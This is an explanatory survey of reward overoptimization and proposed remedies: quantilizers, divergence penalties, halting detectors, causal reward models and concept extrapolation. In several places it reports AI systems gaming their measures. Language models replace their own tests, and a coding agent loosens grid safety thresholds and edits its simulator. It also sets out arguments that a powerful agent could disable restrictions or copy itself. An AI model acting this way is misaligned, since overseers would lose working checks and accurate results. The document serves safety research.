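Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain a fall in true reward. Reddy M and Karmakar show that if the proxy and true reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ, picking the best of N candidates by the proxy gains ρ times as much as picking by the true reward, for every N. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is halved but keeps growing with N. In their larger experiment, the simple verifier had about that correlation, but at N = 4,096 its picks earned only 32% of what the best candidates earned, so normal noise does not fully explain the shortfall.

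Gao and colleagues expect that regime breakdown causes most of the fall in their gold scores, and that noise and mistaken causal links mainly make the initial rise less steep. They did not test this explanation, and their example shows why it is hard to check. If longer answers were better in the training data, length may have improved them and would stop helping only at some point beyond the data. Or length may never have helped, and informative answers just happened to be longer. The reward model would learn to favour length in either case.

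Rare errors in the proxy can make true quality rise and then fall through regime breakdown. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy matches it exactly except for one answer in 1,000, which gets an enormous score whatever its quality.

| N | Chance that the N answers include such an error | Average quality of the pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
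| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

The pick ends up only as good as a random answer. The collapse in the small program experiment was similar, since the final value of 0.10 was still slightly above the 0.08 of a random candidate.

A mistaken causal link can also produce a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose a language model first earns more reward by writing better programs, then learns to replace the tests. Replacing the tests never made a program correct, even the first time. The share of correct programs still rises while the model is writing better ones, then falls as it replaces the tests instead.

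The curve alone therefore can't identify the cause. Researchers would have to vary only the suspected feature within its usual range, for instance by padding ordinary answers, and see whether the gold score changes. In some cases the cause is clear without such a test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, though apologizing does not generally make an answer better.

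The legal experiment involved both failures. Its formula left out correctness from the start, and accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell early in training, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, with no sign of an initial rise. But the extra words did not reduce accuracy as long as the last line still fitted within the token limit, so that limit may account for much of the later collapse.

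### What the experiments leave out

The experiments need a goal that is easy to measure, such as a gold score, a passed test or a known legal answer, but developers rely on proxies mostly where they have no such measure. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model may differ from what people want, and that people may prefer answers that only appear good. Their curves account for neither gap. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can. Their best-of-N tests stop at N = 60,000, and the curve may change shape beyond that.

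### Whether simple models can test the most extreme claim

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider a far more extreme failure: the hypothesis that pursuing almost any specified goal hard enough would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a model would have to contain to test the usual argument for it, which runs as follows:

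- People cannot specify their values perfectly.
- An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their surroundings.
- Restrictions will not stop a powerful enough agent, which could act through people, copy itself, disable the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

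Kovarik and colleagues compare testing arguments for extinction risk from AI to testing an argument that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test that argument, however precise it is. By the same reasoning, a model of extinction risk must let the agent take apart nearly everything in its world, include an outcome that represents extinction, and offer some way around restrictions. It also can't treat happiness or harm as a basic ingredient, for instance by giving the agent a button marked "harm". Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model with all these features would be too complex for rigorous proofs. Experiments with real, powerful AI could cause extinction. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it exists.

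This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from experiments like the ones above. A program that picks the best of 8,192 answers cannot use up anyone's resources, so the fact that it doesn't is no evidence that a powerful agent would leave people alone. A falling gold score also doesn't show that such an agent would kill them. A blog post about the paper, *Extinction Risks from AI Invisible to Science*, adds that AI researchers' usual methods would probably not have found evidence for the hypothesis even if it were true.

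The pessimistic conclusion is less well supported. The requirements apply to a single model that tests the whole argument at once, and Kovarik and colleagues accept that simpler models could inform separate parts of it. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected features is relevant to the disruption step, and language models that replace their own tests are evidence about restrictions. How the parts combine would remain uncertain, as with the greenhouse experiments on wheat. Kovarik and colleagues also say that a model too complex for proofs could still be used for experiments. They do not prove that the complexity is unavoidable, and say only that each requirement seems to add to it.

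A developer deciding when to stop training needs to know how much optimization makes a particular proxy dangerous, and even a proof of the hypothesis would not supply that amount. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the claim that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization from the stronger claim that a single amount is dangerous for all of them. If goal number 1 becomes dangerous at 1 unit of optimization, goal number 2 at 2 units, and so on without end, the weaker claim is true and the stronger one is false, and most goals are safe at any amount that people could achieve. Kovarik and colleagues consider only the weaker claim, and say that the optimization it requires may be unattainable. Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues measured the amounts at which particular proxies failed, but those failures were much milder than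 extinction.

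## Limiting optimization to the tested range

A developer who doesn't know where a proxy fails can still keep the optimizer within the range where the proxy was tested. The wheat program can do this with a ceiling of 100 kg per hectare, but an AI system with many ways to raise its proxy may have no single quantity to limit. Researchers have therefore looked for more general ways to restrict the search while keeping the proxy. Most of these methods compare the system's behavior with a base, a way of acting that people have already observed and are willing to trust.

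### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. The designer starts with a base distribution, which might give each action the probability that a human expert would take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy and draws one from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1, it samples from the base distribution itself. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under the base distribution.

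Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. Scaling this total up to 1 multiplies each of them by 1/q, and every other action drops to zero, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If action a does an expected harm of c(a), which can't be negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

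The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base. If the base has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous or why the proxy overrates them. A maximizer has no such limit, since it always takes the action with the highest score, even if that action is disastrous. According to MIRI, Taylor's institute, quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

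Suppose farmers choose wheat doses evenly between 0 and 100 kg, except that one in 1,000 misreads the label and applies 500 kg. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and the planner's straight line as its proxy would choose the 500 kg dose 10% of the time, the most the limit allows, and a dose just under 100 kg the rest of the time. The average gain would be about 3.6 tonnes, compared with 0 for the planning program.

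Best-of-N selection has a similar limit, because the chance that an answer appears among N draws is at most N times its usual probability.

### Where the guarantee fails

The limit is useless if the base is unsafe. If the base has a 1% risk of disaster and q = 0.01, the limit on the quantilizer's risk is 100%. Safety also depends on which actions are common in the base. MIRI discusses the worry that a system designed to accept good enough results might build a maximizer to get them. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building maximizers is rare in the base. But programmers run optimizers every day, so a base made from their actions might offer little protection.

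Repeated choices can also multiply the risk. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a human takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. The human's risk is one in a million. If each step has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three with certainty. Each step stays within the limit of 100 times the human's probability, but over three steps the risk increases by a factor of 100³, or a million. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would limit the risk to at most 1 in 10,000.

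Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what the guarantee requires of the proxy. Suppose the proxy overrates actions by k on average in the base and never underrates any. Then the quantilizer's true performance is at least its proxy score minus k/q. If proxy scores in the base are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k = 0.01, the guarantees are:

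| q | Average proxy score | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

If the proxy can also underrate actions by any amount, this guarantee no longer holds. Large hidden benefits in the base may offset large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms but lose the benefits. Carey proves that in this case only imitating the base has a guarantee.

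Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using human play as the base. In one, a car had to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and a maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. The tested systems had only samples of human play and could only approximate a quantilizer.

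The online reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A reply in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls training one an open problem.

### Penalties for departing from the base

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty from the proxy. They train the model to maximize

average U − β × (KL divergence from the base),

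where the base is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. A larger β keeps the model closer to the base. But the KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, so a policy can make a few answers vastly more likely without paying much.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail in this way if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, suppose an answer's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and is independent of the answer's quality. A policy could copy the base except that it raises the chance of an error above t to 10/t.

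| t | New chance of such an error | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

The second policy achieves the same rise with about a five-hundredth of the penalty, and its answers are no better than the base's. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence would be about 10 in both rows. Kwa and colleagues show that with any heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small divergence. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, and one that moves further from the base might also score well and give better answers.

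A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not do this, because it can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely, and the first policy already makes large errors ten million times as likely. But it might still gain nothing while staying within its limit on harm. Kwa and colleagues also study what happens when a system keeps only answers with a proxy score above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the base's level.

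If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. In one counterexample, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for ordinary answers and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting hard enough on the proxy then yields only ordinary answers.

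Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found mostly light ones. They also searched a tiny part of the possible inputs for ones that the larger model overrated. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. Scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell anyway, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

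### A penalty for correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average, under the new policy, of (new probability)/(base probability) − 1. Because χ² uses this ratio and not its logarithm, it heavily penalizes making a rare action much more likely. Of the two policies in the last table, the one with almost no KL penalty has a χ² of 100 million, and the other has a χ² of 100,000.

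They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the base. Measure both in standard deviations. The proxy is then r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward in the base. Moving away from the base can raise the average error by at most √χ², so

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

For a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, χ² is 1/q − 1. If the correlation r between the proxy and the true value is 0.8 and proxy scores are normal, taking the top half guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations. Taking the top tenth doesn't guarantee any gain, because the lower bound is just below zero, though the real gain could be much larger. If the policy ever does something the base never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

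Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that each policy reaches, and not just its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked very similar to the base, action by action. Over time it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. These are the average true rewards in three simulations, where higher is better:

| Policy | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) |
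| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented the collapse in all three environments. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results use the best weight for each penalty, and finding that weight required measuring the true reward. For a language model, the chi-squared penalty raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94, slightly more than the KL penalty's 16.81.

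### Objectives that stop rewarding more

A designer can also change the proxy to reduce the reward for going to extremes. Suppose the wheat program gets no extra reward for a predicted gain above 4 tonnes. Every dose from 100 to 500 kg then gets the same score, so the program could still pick 500 kg.

Uncertainty about yields makes this worse. If the program models yields as varying with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, its average capped reward is 3.6 at 100 kg and almost exactly 4 at 500 kg, so it will choose 500 kg to avoid falling short of the target. Subtracting a kilogram of grain from the reward for each kilogram of fertilizer would lower its choice to about 149 kg. Penalizing yields both above and below 4 tonnes would keep its choice at 100 kg.

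It also matters whether the designer caps the score of each answer or the average score. A cap on each answer's score rules out heavy-tailed errors, since no error can be very large. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap on the average score, combined with a KL penalty, can let such errors through, because the policy can reach the cap with a few absurdly overrated answers and otherwise copy the base model.

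Caps also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program. Most of its profit or loss may come from a few extreme days, and capped rewards don't reflect how extreme those days are. For video games, researchers have capped each change in score at 1 point without such problems. Forethought's newsletter discusses a gentler approach, in which each additional unit is worth less to the system than the last.

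### Detectors that halt the system

Designers can add a detector that stops the system when it leaves the tested range, instead of changing the system's objective. For the wheat program, the detector only has to check the dose. For a more complex system, the detector could be a network trained to distinguish new situations from those in the base. Laidlaw and colleagues train such a network to estimate their penalty, and the same network could trigger an alarm.

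With many measurements, almost every situation is new in some way. Suppose a detector monitors 100 independent quantities and halts the system if any of them leaves the range that contained 99% of its test values. It would halt in 63% of ordinary situations. To reduce this to 1%, each range would have to contain 99.99% of the test values, and the detector would miss more real departures. It would also miss new combinations of values that are each within range. Halting also has to be safe, and it might not be for an aircraft in flight.

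An optimizer may also have a reason to disable the detector. In Marklund and colleagues' electricity grid example, a coding agent earns reward for reducing outages. Most of these outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also changes the simulator that tests its code. The detector therefore has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it, and even then the agent may find harmful options that don't set it off.

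### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer would have to provide if nothing restrained the agent. In their model, each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent information about these rewards, and the agent turns it into a proxy. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy. The result counts as a catastrophe if the average true reward is below a threshold, s, which is no higher than the reward from the best policy chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward.

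Let b be the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in square brackets is roughly proportional to the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome. That outcome may be out of reach, so the designer has to supply about 1/p alternatives.

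If s = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. Someone who says which of two answers is better provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, or 4 trillion if p is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement is even larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But identifying an acceptable outcome can take much less information than describing it in full, especially if many outcomes are acceptable.

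The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. This is clearly false, and a second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same reward. Only the rewards of different groups are still assumed to be independent. In this theorem, p is the chance of reaching the most attainable group. If an agent could reach some group 90% of the time, the requirement in the example would fall from 4 million bits to fewer than 5.

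Marklund and colleagues expect p to stay tiny because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyze, an environment makes either every outcome in a group attainable or none of them. This assumption seems too strong, because an agent will almost never produce one exact record of every sensor reading on a power grid, but it can easily produce some record in which the lights stay on. But "the lights stay on" is too broad to define a group, since it includes outcomes that are terrible in other ways. The size of p depends on how narrow the groups must be, which nobody has measured.

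The proof also assumes that what is attainable carries no information about what is good. But people have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an agent could learn about their preferences from it. The theorem also requires the designer to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover objectives that people keep correcting.

### Goldilocks' law

The same paper proves that restraint can make a poor proxy useful, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. Start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, and let the base choose among them at random. The agent maximizes

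λ × (expected proxy) − (KL divergence from the base),

where λ is the strength of optimization. Suppose that some of these policies are in fact better than others. Then for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than the base.

The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, where η is a small positive number. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward at first rises at a rate of η times the variance of the true reward among the base's policies. For example, suppose the base chooses equally between two policies with outcomes worth 0.4 and 0.6, so the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 raises the average true reward from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

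That is a very small improvement, and the theorem does not guarantee one of any particular size. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so a developer's own proxy may not be suitable. If the agronomists used greenness as their proxy and the program could only dye leaves, even gentle optimization would not help. The theorem does not specify which λ to use, either. Marklund and colleagues' claim that the right constraints yield "valuable outcomes" is therefore much stronger than what they prove.

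### What restraint gives up

A limit on how much more likely a disaster can become also applies to discoveries. Suppose a medical researcher would propose a working cure for some cancer once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the researcher's behavior as its base would propose one at most once in 10 million. Marklund and colleagues point out that very capable AI is promising because it could do things people don't know how to do, and such things are rare or absent in any base distribution of human actions.

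Limiting optimization sacrifices more performance on long tasks. Suppose a plan consists of 1,000 choices, and a human gets each one right half the time, independently. Human plans average 500 right choices, and the top 1% average about 542. A quantilizer that took the top half at every step could get all 1,000 right, but the limit on its expected harm would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the expected harm of a human plan, which is too high to be useful.

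Limiting optimization to the tested range sacrifices little when the base already contains good options that people choose too rarely, as may have been the case in the traffic and glucose simulations. It sacrifices more when the best options lie outside the base, as in the invented wheat field, where a ceiling of 100 kg gives up 2.25 of the 6.25 tonnes available. The agronomists could recover most of that by raising the ceiling in tested steps, and an AI developer could add new behaviour to the base after testing it. Without those tests, the limit would no longer prevent extreme optimization, because taking the top 1% twice in a row is the same as taking the top 1 in 10,000 once.

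## Objectives meant to hold under strong optimization

Quantilizers and penalties restrain the search but keep the flawed proxy. Some researchers have instead looked for objectives that would still track the goal under strong optimization.

### Proxies that cause the goal

A designer can start by rewarding a cause of the goal. In the wheat field example, this rules out rewarding greenness but still allows rewarding fertilizer use, and 500 kg of fertilizer ruins the harvest.

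Suppose that everything the optimizer can do affects the goal V only through the proxy U, so that V = h(U). If h also rises over the whole range of U that the optimizer can reach, then the option with the highest U has the highest V, however extreme that option is. Fertilizer fails the second condition because h starts to fall at 250 kg, and the Soviet factories' nail count fails the first because a smaller mould also changes what each nail is worth.

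Designers can often do better by choosing a cause closer to the goal as the proxy. In the second invented field, a program that maximized the weight of grain on standing stalks just before harvest would select 200 kg, because fallen stalks lower this proxy too. But closer causes usually take longer to measure.

Many proxies do not cause the goal. A pupil's test score is an effect of understanding, and a reward model's score is an estimate of how people would judge an answer. Raising that score does not itself improve the answer. So when researchers want a "causal" reward model, they mean one whose score responds only to features that make answers better, such as accuracy.

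### Reward models trained to ignore irrelevant features

A reward model normally turns an answer into a long list of numbers and computes a score from all of them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which compresses that list into two shorter ones and computes the score from the first only. The first list has 128 numbers and is meant to hold what makes answers better, and the second has 512 and is meant to hold everything else. An extra component is trained to predict people's preferences from the second list, and training also adjusts that list to make the predictions fail. Another component is trained to rebuild the original numbers from both lists, which discourages training from discarding information.

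Researchers used CausalRM and three other reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, then measured how often its final answers were correct.

| Reward model | Problems like those in training (%) | Other problem sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
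| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM did best, but GoalRM, which does not separate relevant from irrelevant features, achieved most of the same gain. InfoRM, which does try to filter out irrelevant information, left the language model much worse than before. The model often stopped giving its final answer in the required format.

In another test, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in a set of dialogues and to 20% of the rejected ones. The standard reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by 11.4 percentage points, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

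It isn't obvious why CausalRM resists the phrase so well. The phrase predicts preference, and training removes whatever predicts preference from the second list, so the phrase might well have ended up in the first. Limits on how much information each list can carry probably explain part of this resistance, since accuracy in this test fell by another 25 points without them. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can recover the relevant features under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that finding causes from preference data alone is, in general, an open problem.

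Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, get their causal information from a language model, which lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. They train their reward model, Crome, on the resulting pairs. They also train it to score two answers as tied when both are matched with an unrelated question, so nobody needs to list the irrelevant features. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8% in one configuration.

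*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards relevance by favouring answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the question. The decoder scored an original answer above a restyled version of it 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. Rewarding relevance can also be a mistake when a request is harmful, because the decoder may score a refusal as off-topic. The method therefore switches off the decoder's signal when it conflicts too strongly with people's preferences.

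A reward model trained for invariance can also remain exploitable. Ideally, its score would stay the same when only an answer's length changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead trains for scores that are statistically independent of length, which is easier to measure, and notes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model gives long answers 1 and short ones −1 on history questions, and does the reverse on science questions. If both subjects are equally common, its scores are independent of length overall, but an optimizer can still gain by padding every history answer. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that penalizing differences between contexts can also make a system consistent by lowering performance where it was reliable instead of raising it elsewhere.

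### How far the gains were tested

Yang and colleagues trained the language model for only one epoch of reinforcement learning. Srivastava and colleagues tested best-of-N selection from N = 4 to N = 32, and used GPT-4 to compare Crome's picks with those of a standard reward model. At N = 4, Crome's picks won 28% of the comparisons and lost 14%. At N = 32, they won 45% and lost 22%. Crome's picks therefore won about twice as often as they lost at both values, but this range is small compared with that of Gao and colleagues, who went up to N = 60,000.

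Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how little a small N can reveal. Rank all possible answers to a question by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The average quality of the pick is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

As N grows, almost all the weight moves to ranks near 1. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ, their results can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. For a flaw in the top thousandth of answers, this limit is about 0.03 at N = 32 but over 0.9999 at N = 10,000. Crome could have such a flaw and still do well in every test that Srivastava and colleagues ran.

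High benchmark accuracy doesn't establish that a reward model will hold up under strong optimization, because it averages over ordinary answers. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly but still failed under best-of-N selection. In another, quality kept rising up to N = 512, although their theory shows that it must eventually fall back to the level of a random answer. In the public data they examined, which had 32 answers per question, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

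### True Names

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers can sometimes replace an approximate proxy with an exact concept. Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its "True Name" if it keeps working under strong optimization.

Wentworth's main example is a secure device that might leak its internal signals by radio. Engineers could design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, but this isn't enough. Suppose an internal signal S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device emits R = S². The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows that S is 0. A better target is zero mutual information, defined as

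I(S; R) = Σ p(s, r) log₂ [p(s, r) / (p(s)p(r))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of possible values. It measures, in bits, how much one signal reveals about the other. In the example it is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 needed to identify S. If it is zero, S and R are independent, and so are S and anything an eavesdropper could compute from R. This covers every method of analysis, including those nobody has invented yet.

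People who discussed the idea online objected that real systems need tolerances, since nobody can confirm from finite data that mutual information is exactly zero. Two unrelated coins may both land heads, heads, tails, and a calculation from those flips alone would find a strong link between them. Wentworth replied that approximation does little harm if it holds everywhere. Suppose U is always within ε of V. If a is the option with the highest U and b the option with the highest V, then

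V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The loss from maximizing U is therefore at most 2ε. The agronomists' straight line is within a quarter of a tonne of the true yield up to 100 kg, so using it to choose a dose under a 100 kg ceiling could lose at most half a tonne. Relying on the line does serious harm only at doses where it approximates yield poorly.

That answer is right, but the acceptable error also depends on how people use the device. Suppose each transmission leaks 0.0001 bits about a secret that is either 0 or 1. After one transmission, an eavesdropper can guess the secret with at most 50.6% accuracy. After 10,000 transmissions, each with fresh noise, the leak could total as much as one bit, so the guarantee no longer limits how accurately the eavesdropper can guess.

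Engineers also have to apply the definition to the right signals. Suppose the device draws a random bit that affects its power use, and its radio signal equals the secret if that bit is 0 and the opposite if it is 1. Neither the power use nor the radio signal reveals anything about the secret alone, but together they reveal it. The one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable if nobody reuses the key, failed for a similar reason. In the early 1940s Soviet key makers printed some pages twice, which later let American codebreakers read all or part of about 3,000 messages. Defenders of True Names accept that a proof depends on its assumptions, but point out that people can also learn from it which assumptions to check.

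Another objection is that one good example proves little. Cryptographers found an exact definition of a leak, but human values may not have an exact definition. Wentworth also gives the example of a nail. Its value is complicated, but competitive markets and sellers' reputations reliably produce good nails, and economists can state when this will fail. A critic replied that people's preferences contradict each other, and that deciding how to resolve the contradictions is itself a question of values. The nail example does not resolve this problem, because buyers mostly agree on what a nail is for.

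One commenter suggested that robustness to optimization may be a consequence of finding a True Name and not the definition of one, much as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia. Wentworth largely agreed. The distinction matters because a designer who knows only that a True Name survives strong optimization has no way to recognize one beforehand.

Wentworth suggests looking for proofs in mathematics and, in other fields, for firm relations between concepts, such as force = mass × acceleration. But that formula fails near the speed of light, as does Newton's formula for kinetic energy. At nine tenths of the speed of light, a force along the direction of motion produces only a twelfth of the acceleration that the formula gives.

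### When concepts come apart

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expects most concepts to break down eventually and asks what an AI system should do when that happens. Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always went with permanent unconsciousness and decay of the brain. Once surgeons learned to stop and restart a patient's heart, doctors began defining death by the state of the brain. A police robot that still used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for stopping their patients' hearts during operations.

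Franklin and colleagues say that only concepts with a mathematical formulation never splinter. This fits mutual information but is too strong for physics. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, lists the change from Newton's physics to relativity as a case of splintering, even though Newton's concepts were mathematical. Armstrong also describes Goodhart problems as splintering, in which a measure stops matching the behaviour people wanted.

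A goal splinters when it has several natural extensions to new conditions and they disagree. Suppose that in the wheat trial each point of greenness always went with 0.4 tonnes of grain, and that a program learns its reward from examples of good and bad plots. Then the reward

w × 0.4 × greenness + (1 − w) × grain

gives every plot in the trial the same score whatever w is. Once dye is available, making the leaves 10 points greener raises the reward by 4w. With w = 1 the program dyes the leaves, with w = 0 it ignores dye, and with w = −1 it bleaches them.

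The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, in which the system generates several extensions of its goal, detects where they disagree, and then asks people to choose or acts cautiously. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, but in the test the coin could be anywhere.

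Their agent first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. From the images it produced two candidate rewards, which turned out to correspond to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each, and the agent then trained on the chosen reward. A "prudent" version instead maximized the average of the two without asking anyone.

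| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Simple rule of moving right | 55.5 |
| Standard training | 59.1 |
| Prudent version | 65.4 |
| Version with one human choice | 71.7 |

This is a real improvement from a single human choice, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. We can't tell how many of those levels were too hard without results for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues call success in one test environment only "a good start".

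More varied training can also work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The range of positions grew fivefold, and the wheat program exceeded its trial by the same factor. The training worked because a coin is worth the same wherever it is, so moderate variation was enough to rule out "go right". But the designers had to know that they needed to vary the coin's position.

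### What could make an extension right

In the coin game, one extension is right because the designers knew what they wanted but failed to express it. Physicists can sometimes use a fact about the world to choose an extension instead. At low speeds, momentum could be defined as either mv or γmv, where γ is the factor from special relativity, because the two are almost equal. In fast collisions only γmv is conserved, and conservation was the main reason for having the concept.

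Franklin and colleagues recommend preserving as much of a concept's meaning as possible, but this leaves open which parts matter most. It helps to ask what the concept was for. Doctors used the concept of death to decide when treatment had become pointless, and they could no longer judge that from a stopped heart. But a concept can serve several purposes that later conflict, and people may have no settled view about which should take priority. Armstrong's slides mention a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. When Yugoslavia broke up, that person's earlier views may not have determined which loyalty should come first. A system could ask what people would approve of afterwards, but a capable optimizer might be able to influence their answer.

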